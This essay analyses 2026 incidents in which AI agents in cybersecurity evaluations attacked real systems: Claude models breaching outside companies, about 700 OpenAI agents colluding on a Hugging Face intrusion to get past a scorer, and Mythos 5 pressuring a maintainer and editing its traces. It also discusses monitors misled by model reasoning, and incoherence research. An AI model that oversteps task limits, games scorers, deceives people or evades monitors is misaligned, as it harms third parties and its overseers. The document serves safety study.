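Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its models can hack. In a fictional scenario, the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises in question. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag. They also stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

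Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one that shared its name, and in four runs it got into the company's systems. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In the third, an internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for other targets and broke into an unrelated company's system.

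Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which mostly described the systems they reached as being part of the exercise. On this account, the models were like Carlsmith's stock trader, with an acceptable objective but false beliefs about the world. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing its own goal. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realized that its target was real.

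Some details in the July report already did not fit this account well. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that the company's system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. It looked for an email address, a phone number and money to open an account with the registry. Anthropic acknowledged that a human participant would probably have realized by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

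A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more careful about similar behavior in its own tests. AISI said it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### The September reversal

Anthropic withdrew its first explanation on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now found two kinds of misalignment in the models' behavior. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

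Lemieux and Abouzeid use "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" as names for patterns rather than traits. This is a sensible precaution, because "the model was reckless" sounds like an explanation of why the model attacked a stranger's system but mostly repeats that the attack happened.

The September report added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but another configuration error stopped the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others, largely because the model had tried to stop.

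Three of the four models left the exercise only after the permitted route had failed. Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 steps attacking its proper target without success, and the other two models' targets had gone offline. The fourth, Mythos 5, chose an outside route early, after it read a document suggesting that its fictional target would install the package.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one. It showed each tool output from the run (the text returned when a model runs a command or opens a web page) to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only three of its actions, or 1%. It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its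 actions and ignored the question in the other 27%.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the model in the original run did not have to address it. The copies also lacked the earlier context, which included the false statement about internet access. Suppose that statement justified starting odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and that each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. The odds would still be about 50 to 1 in favor of a simulation after one output, but about 10 to 1 against it after ten independent outputs. The early misreadings were therefore excusable given the prompt, but reaching the same conclusion a thousand steps later was not, unless all the outputs had a shared explanation, such as an extremely faithful copy of the internet. Mythos 5 settled on something like that,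 which is a convenient hypothesis because hardly any evidence can count against it.

The model also became less likely over time to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic measured this by pausing the run at many points and asking the model. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real effects in up to 88% of its answers. The figure was around 15% by about action 250 and near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. If the model had simply been confused, the growing evidence should have made it more likely to acknowledge real effects. Some of the change may have come from the software, which twice replaced the model's history with a summary because the history was too long to keep in full. The figure dropped after the first replacement and jumped to about 40% after the second.

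Anthropic then edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding technical details typical of real systems, and let the model continue from there. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added details. In one replay it wrote that this looked like the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

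A blunter edit worked better. When one added line stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. This is a fairly good sign, since a model unconcerned about real victims would have had no reason to prefer a simulated registry.

The researchers also inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been taking it.

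Anthropic calls the message a reminder, but the original prompt hadn't specified which systems were in scope, so this was the first time the model was given the rule. It seems unlikely to have forgotten the rule after three turns. The decline may partly come from the experiment's design, because the turns after the message were presumably taken from the original run. The model would then have seen a record of itself ignoring the rule and may have continued in the same way.

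### What the other models got wrong

The research model and Opus 4.7 went through similar tests, with different results.

| Model | What it got wrong | Correction with little or no effect | Correction that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Treated the real internet as simulated | Technical details typical of real systems | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Treated the internet as a replica, and nearby systems as targets for other contestants | The name of a real company | A statement, inserted into its own reasoning, that the situation was real |
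| Opus 4.7 | Assumed that a real company had agreed to take part | A record showing that the business had existed for years | A notice that access was not permitted |

Replays of the research model's run undermine the reassurance that Anthropic took from the model in July. Anthropic restarted the run many times from the moment the model recognized the company's name, and let it take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic says the model would probably stop eventually if it had a small, independent chance of stopping at each step, but might never stop if its decisions were closely correlated. Anthropic doesn't know which is the case.

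Opus 4.7 is the closest of the three to an honest mistake. It took some action against the company in about 69% of unedited replays. When the company's system gave notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read things without changing anything. This counts as passing the belief test because the model changed its behavior when corrected on a fact, whether the company had consented. A separate note from the operator stopped the model completely, but that shows only that it obeys instructions. Still, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in just 1.5% of replays, even though it could work out the answer. When the researchers asked who had authorized it to attack a real company, it conceded every time that nobody had.

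Each model was wrong about the one fact that would have kept it from pursuing the flag. Opus 4.7 readily accepted that the company was real, because it had a different reason to continue. The way the cases were chosen guarantees some of this pattern. Anthropic was searching for intrusions, so a run in which a model recognized the fact and stopped would not have become an incident. The replays are better evidence of a bias toward believing whatever let the models continue, because they include the occasions when the model stopped.

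### A false belief or a wrong priority?

A simple model helps to separate the two readings. Let $p$ be the probability that the system assigns to its target being real, $H$ the weight it gives to harming a real stranger, and $V$ the value it places on getting the flag. It goes ahead when

$$pH < V, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{V}{H}.$$

A false belief makes $p$, the system's estimate of the chance that the target is real, too low, while recklessness makes $H$, the weight it gives to harming a stranger relative to getting the flag, too low. If harm counts 100 times as much as the flag, the system stops once it thinks there is a 1% chance that the target is real. If harm counts only 1.1 times as much, the system carries on until it is about 91% sure that the target is real.

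Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence was suggestive and changed course when it was unambiguous, which fits an agent that needs very strong evidence before it changes course. We should not want an agent like that working on real systems, even if its beliefs are accurate. Someone who would never fire a gun they knew was loaded, but would pull the trigger on one that was probably empty, accepts too much risk, and judging the odds more accurately would not fix that.

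Treating $p$ as independent of the system's goals is too simple. In one of Anthropic's replayed conversations, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. In 56% of the cases where the model admitted some chance of real harm and had to explain why it was continuing, it fell back on certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in 7% of them. An ordinary error in $p$ would not depend on whether the model had just been asked to justify itself.

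The capability test gives mixed evidence on whether the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident was a defect of competence or of goals. A model that weighed the evidence properly would have been nearly certain that it was on the real internet, and in Anthropic's replays such certainty kept Mythos 5 from taking its original route, which suggests a competence failure. But Mythos 5 already had most of the ability it needed, since fresh copies read the individual outputs well enough. The research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable, spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) deliberating over whether the internet was real, while Mythos 5 never tested the question systematically.

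More capable models were not reliably safer. Anthropic built a simulated exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for the older Opus 4.6. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The order of the models is more informative than the rates themselves, which mean little because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models were right when they said that the environment was fake.

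The belief test also gives a mixed result. Suggestive evidence changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did, which suggests that its priorities explain its behavior. But it did act differently after a flat statement, so its beliefs seem to have mattered too. Even flat statements may not always be enough. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in AISI's tests the model continued after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people unrelated to the exercise.

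The training history gives some further support to the goal reading. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on a few early "alignment environments". In some of these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only for accepting failure. The company released the other version because employees found it much more usable, and now calls removing the environments a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a half-trained Mythos 5 and continued the training with a larger set of these environments. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The added training rewarded giving up at the right time. It may also have taught some skill at recognizing impossible tasks, but a lack of that skill was hardly the released model's main problem.

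The failure is best explained as both recklessness and biased reasoning. Recklessness is a goal failure in the sense used here, because the model competently ignored a limit that its developers wanted it to respect. Biased reasoning is partly a competence failure, because the model is wrong about the world, but the task seems to push the error in a particular direction. Better reasoning would prevent some of the harm, but it would not help when the evidence is ambiguous and a model correctly estimates a 20% chance of hurting someone, then goes ahead.

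It is less clear whether this was goal misgeneralization. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or application was fake. A habit of assuming a simulation and then doing whatever works would suit such training, much as running to the right suited the CoinRun levels, but would fail on the real internet. However, the habit became less frequent as training went on, and some of the tasks had no proper solution. Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in their willingness to cross boundaries. It found no definite root cause for the biased reasoning.

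### Why written reasoning favors the innocent reading

Anthropic had every log it needed in July but was still misled, because the logs included the model's own explanation. A model's written reasoning also misled one of the company's automated monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because it treated everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% after the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results.

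A model that reasons its way to an excuse leaves a record that looks like an honest mistake. Anyone who classifies the incident from that record will tend to count a goal failure as a competence failure, which affects the detection ratio. An editor who used Anthropic's July account would have had good reason to classify the incident that way. Few incidents get a second investigation with replays, so a first classification like this one would normally stand.

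Yet the September account doesn't fit the AIID's label for AI pursuing its own goals very well either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. The models were trying to get the flag, as someone had told them to do. If the database still gave all four incidents that label, the count would change significantly, because the category now holds at most eight.

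### How far the second account can be trusted

The September report is better supported than the July one, but it also has weaknesses. Language models graded most of the outputs, and people could not check all of them. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other. The edited transcripts are also artificial. Most replays began partway through a run, after the model had already done questionable things, so they can't show how often a model would reach that point on its own.

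Tools for reading the model's internal activity add only a little evidence. One of them translates that activity into sentences, which contained signs that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model described it as simulated in its written reasoning. But the tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

A company that investigates itself also has an interest in the result. The reversal made Anthropic's product look worse, which is a reason to believe it, but the more flattering findings need more scrutiny. Anthropic says the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But in Anthropic's own simulated software tasks, which had nothing to do with hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment about 60% of the time. Those tasks were impossible to finish within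 the limits, and nobody knows how often ordinary work includes such tasks.

Mythos 5 left its actions in plain view in the logs, but it was not completely candid about possible harm. When the researchers presented a question as a private note that operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible real harm in 27% of its answers, up from 13%. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. This falls well short of scheming, and the company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

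### What the transcript scans can show

None of these incidents came to light through a victim's complaint. By the time Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which turned up only because staff were collecting transcripts for METR.

Anthropic responded with a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including non-security tests, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

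The result makes it unlikely that Anthropic's records hold large numbers of equally serious intrusions, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a model would behave this way when it had the chance. The four incidents involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million of the transcripts searched. The July search covered only runs where Claude could have reached the internet, and there the count was six in 141,006, or one in 23,500. That rate is about 3,000 times as high, and even that search probably included many runs in which the model never had a reason to leave the exercise. A better rate would count only runs in which the model had both the opportunity and a reason to leave, but nobody has measured how many there were.

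Finding the four known incidents again is also only a modest check on the search. A search with a 50% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The check is weaker still because the people who designed the search already knew what the four looked like. Using Claude as the reviewer raises further doubt, given how easily Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded another Claude-based monitor.

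The search was also not designed to find wrong goals in general. Its first stage kept only cases with signs of internet access, so it would have excluded a model that faked its results or quietly cut corners inside a sealed environment.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, in which models submitted forms on real websites when they should not have, or worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on July 18 about an unsolved homicide. The police system flagged the tip as spam. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police say that Anthropic discovered this on September 28, almost three weeks after it reported the results of the big search. That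 search reported only on incidents of similar or worse severity and found none, so these cases don't contradict it, but they show that plenty of other unwanted behavior remained to be discovered.

Anthropic explained the false tip more cautiously than it had explained the July incidents. It said that, based on the transcript, the model seemed to be making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change this view.

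### METR's investigation

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents independently. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. It did publish two other pieces of work on Anthropic that are easy to confuse with the investigation. One is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a fairly light review that relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it. The other, released on November 5, is about Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is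 separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

For now, outsiders can check the Mythos 5 incident most directly, because Anthropic has published a transcript of that run. They still largely have to take Anthropic's word that no model had goals beyond its task and that the wider search found nothing else as serious.

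## Does the mix change as AI agents become more capable?

The Claude break-ins involved some of the most capable AI agents of 2026. They could be the start of a trend in which goal failures make up a growing share of incidents, or they could be exceptions, with mistakes still causing most incidents.

If goal failures have been rare because systems lacked the skill, access or time for them, they should become more common as agents improve, both in absolute terms and relative to competence failures.

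A rival theory predicts that mistakes will remain the most common cause of incidents. On this theory, AI systems mostly fail incoherently, by losing track of what they are doing, undoing their own work, or taking actions that serve no goal. Longer projects give such systems more chances to go wrong. More capable agents would then cause bigger accidents because people would trust them with bigger jobs, but those accidents would rarely be part of pursuing any goal.

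### The hot mess theory

The usual worry about wrong goals assumes that a system will consistently pursue a bad objective through a long series of actions. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on behavior, and that it should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to be ranked lower for coherence.

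Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took the idea from opinions to measurements. The team worked in Anthropic's fellowship program and included Sohl-Dickstein. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its results around that average. Error-incoherence is 0 when a model fails in the same way every time and 1 when its failures have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues treat bias as a sign that a system is consistently pursuing a wrong objective, and variance as a sign of an industrial accident.

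Suppose an agent tries to fix the same bug ten times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. The right result is always 1.

| Failures in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

An agent that always fails is consistent, so all of its error is bias. An agent that fails once in ten tries has an average score of 0.9, which is 0.1 short of the target. Squaring that shortfall gives a bias term of 0.01, and the other 0.09 of its error is variance. This agent is by far the best of the three, but its failures are the most incoherent because variance makes up the largest share of its error.

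### Results by length and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so these models were well behind the agents in the 2026 incidents. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems from GitHub, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as its attitude to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, they measured error with a formula suited to probabilities instead of squared distances, and two alternative formulas gave similar results.

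The clearest result is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every model and kind of task tested. When Sonnet 4 was asked the same question about disconnection repeatedly, it gave a different response nearly every time.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split answers to the same question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. Coding attempts with more actions than the median showed the same difference. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly less incoherent for every model except Sonnet 4. Length itself is therefore probably not the cause, and a model may instead reason for longer because its reasoning has already become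 incoherent.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models did better on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent than smaller models' errors. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

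One reason to expect this is that small deviations build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. But once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, it can't average that action with other attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude in their blog post on the paper that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

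They make an important exception, which they express by dividing bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

Here $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ is the average gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Goal misgeneralization would fall under $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$, and reward hacking under $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$. The researchers believe the rewards in their tasks had no serious problems. Where the reward is badly chosen, they worry that $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ would become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources would shrink. Their theory therefore predicts that misgeneralized goals will be rare, but it allows for frequent reward hacking.

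### Objections to the measure

The main dispute is over whether variance on benchmark questions is evidence about a model's goals. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that it is very weak evidence. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its tiny error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but that doesn't show it couldn't work steadily against human interests. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

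The coding example shows how far the measure can depart from the ordinary meaning of the word. For a single outcome that goes wrong with probability $p$, the error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p.$$

Any rare failure is incoherent by this measure, whatever its cause. Suppose a bookkeeping agent steals money in 1% of the sessions where it could, and plans each theft carefully. If the target is never stealing, its error-incoherence is 99%. The measure can also mislead in the other direction. A model with a false belief about chemistry may give the same wrong answer every time, so its error is pure bias even though it is a competence failure.

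One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM and accepted part of the criticism, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. A later version of the blog post uses the term "error incoherence" and lists open-ended goals and hidden objectives among the things the method can't measure with confidence.

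RobertM also complains that the paper emphasizes the cases where larger models were more incoherent, when most of its experiments showed no change or the opposite. A commenter who defended the paper called the results mixed, and RobertM revised some of his wording. The blog post now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. That seems right, and it means the paper offers little support for Sohl-Dickstein's original claim that smarter systems are generally less coherent.

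The finding about length holds up better. More mistakes on longer tasks don't automatically mean more incoherence. In the one-test example, more mistakes mean *less* incoherence, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. This weakens another commenter's objection that the finding is trivial because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes.

The paper's defender also gave a reason why variance might be evidence about goals after all. If AI systems' skills come to carry over to new situations more reliably than their intended goals do, as happened with the CoinRun agent, then an advanced system would pursue the wrong goal competently and should fail in the same direction each time. If advanced models instead fail in a different way each time, that is some evidence against a skilled system with a wrong goal. The defender wasn't sure how strong the evidence is, and thought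 a well-calibrated summary of the paper would call it "extremely weak". RobertM replied that a deceptive schemer would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it.

The defense works only if the tasks can reveal a wrong goal. A chemistry question can't, because a model gains nothing by choosing the wrong answer. The questions about disconnection come closer, but they record what a model writes about itself. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model's statements changed while its actions stayed the same. A better test would put agents in situations where they could gain something by breaking a rule, as the July 2026 incidents did by accident, and record what they do.

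### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a flag from a target program by exploiting one particular weakness, and was told that other approaches would fail. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

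Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that reached private database records and private repositories. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Early on July 12, most of the agents stopped running, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

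The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. They had already found a shortcut to the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't earned in the intended way. They hoped Hugging Face's private data would help them get around this check. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack.

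OpenAI first gave a milder description. According to Fortune (2026), it said in July that the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malicious intent, and the magazine described them as looking for answers that would let them pass. On that description, the agents went too far in pursuit of the assigned task. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents were already confident that their task had no solution and were trying to get a passing score anyway, which is reward hacking, or at least attempted reward hacking. OpenAI later called the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

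A false belief also contributed to the attack. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Correcting their belief would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have made the agents honest, because they would have cheated sooner.

The agents understood what they were allowed to do. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part and a few that held back from particular steps, but none of the agents tried to alert a human. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

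### A mess with a steady aim

The attack does not fully match either prediction. Individual agents often behaved incoherently, yet hundreds of them worked toward the same goal for days. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Others crashed their own runs, made confident but wrong predictions, or accidentally impersonated one another.

They managed this partly because they corrected one another. When one agent tried a risky experiment and never came back, others warned the group not to repeat it. When an agent announced a false pattern, others posted counterexamples. Hägele and colleagues doubted that averaging several attempts would be practical for agents acting in the world, because they usually can't reset it and try again. But a large group can carry on after losing a few members to a bad idea. Measurements of one model working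 alone may therefore underestimate how steadily a group of its copies can pursue a goal.

The attack also shows how much error-incoherence depends on which agents we count. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase, over 90% quickly joined the attack. If we treat them as repeated samples of one situation, their error-incoherence was below 10%, which looks like the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But if OpenAI launched, say, 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were only 3.5% of them, and the error-incoherence would be 96.5%, which looks like rare noise. Neither figure is a proper measurement, because the agents had different tasks and influenced one another.

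Most agents with impossible tasks may never have found the board. If the 20,000 agents had been spread evenly over the targets, 6,000 to 8,000 would have had impossible tasks, and the 1,200 on the board would be at most 15–20% of them.

The best candidate for a misgeneralized goal is helping other agents. Many agents shared discoveries that did not raise their own scores, and some arranged to send the group information that would arrive only after their own runs had ended. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Perhaps every partner in training was legitimate, so "help other agents" and "help the agents you are supposed to work with" earned the same reward. On an unauthorized message board, the two goals call for different behavior, much as getting the coin and reaching the right-hand wall did in CoinRun once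 the coin was moved.

An agent might instead have helped because it expected help in return, or because it treated messages from other agents as instructions. Some agents that sacrificed their own runs believed they had already ruined their chances of passing and had little to lose. Deciding between these explanations would require the training data and further experiments, and the investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

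### The AI Security Institute's runs

Later the same month, AISI tested seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in the same run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
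| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to pressure the maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

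AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete the exercise, so this is a case of pursuing an assigned task past its limits. It has an element of reward hacking, since a solution obtained by deceiving an outsider would be little evidence of the model's ability to break into the simulated network. But AISI does not report that the agent tried to fool the institute about how it had solved the exercise. The deception also wasn't scheming in the sense used here, because the agent deceived strangers to reach a goal that AISI had given it.

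Impossible tasks explain only part of this behavior. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the exercise seem impossible to the agent unless it went beyond the task. But in others, the agent went outside the exercise even though it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet this way or not to deceive people, because AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training.

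Unlike most incident reports, these runs let us calculate how often agents took unsanctioned action. Mythos 5 did so in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. This is only weak evidence that the rate changes with capability. GPT-5.6 Sol was capable enough to take part in the Hugging Face attack, so the gap may have more to do with training than with skill. The other models had no cases in 44 runs, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

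### A case from ordinary use

After the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published an attack on him. The agent was not taking part in a hacking test. It ran on OpenClaw, the same software as the agent in the gym case.

The agent may have written the post to get its code accepted through public pressure. If so, it went beyond the limits of decent behavior in pursuit of its task, and it chose an ineffective method, since insulting a volunteer in public seldom changes his mind. Or the post may have had no further aim. Language models learn from many texts by people who feel wronged, and the rejection may simply have prompted the agent to produce similar writing.

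A misgeneralized goal could also explain the agent's behavior. Coding agents train on tasks with technical obstacles such as failing tests, and a good agent keeps working until it gets past them. A maintainer's refusal also keeps the agent from finishing its work, but the agent is supposed to accept it. An agent that had learned to overcome whatever blocks its code would do well in training and then behave badly toward Shambaugh.

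Replaying the agent from the moment of rejection could help, as it did with Mythos 5. If the attacks stopped when an investigator added a note saying that nothing anyone writes will get the code accepted, the post was probably a means of getting the code in. If the agent attacked in only two replays out of a hundred, with or without the note, a chance outburst would be more plausible than a settled goal, though the bookkeeping example shows why a low rate can't prove that. The published post alone is compatible with any of these explanations because it is a single outcome.

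### Why misgeneralization is hard to show

| Case | Most likely classification | Possible misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Reward hacking | Helping any other agent, authorized or not |
| AISI runs | Pursuit of the assigned task past its limits | Solving the exercise by any route that works |
| matplotlib post | Pursuit of the assigned task past its limits, with low confidence | Overcoming whatever blocks the code |

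All three cases look more like goal failures than simple competence failures, but none clearly shows goal misgeneralization. By definition, that requires a correct training reward, and outsiders don't know how developers rewarded these models. Wijk and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. If cheating using those boards ever earned a higher reward, the reward was faulty and the agents learned the behavior it reinforced. The same conduct would count as goal misgeneralization only if honest work had consistently earned more reward.

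The stricter definition from Shah and colleagues also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation. If the task was to break an impossible ExploitGym target in the intended way, no agent was capable of it. But the task could also be described as trying the permitted route and stopping if it failed, which every agent could have done. This seems the more sensible description of what OpenAI wanted. Whether the case fits the definition then depends on whether training ever rewarded agents for stopping. If it seldom did, the fault again lies partly with the reward.

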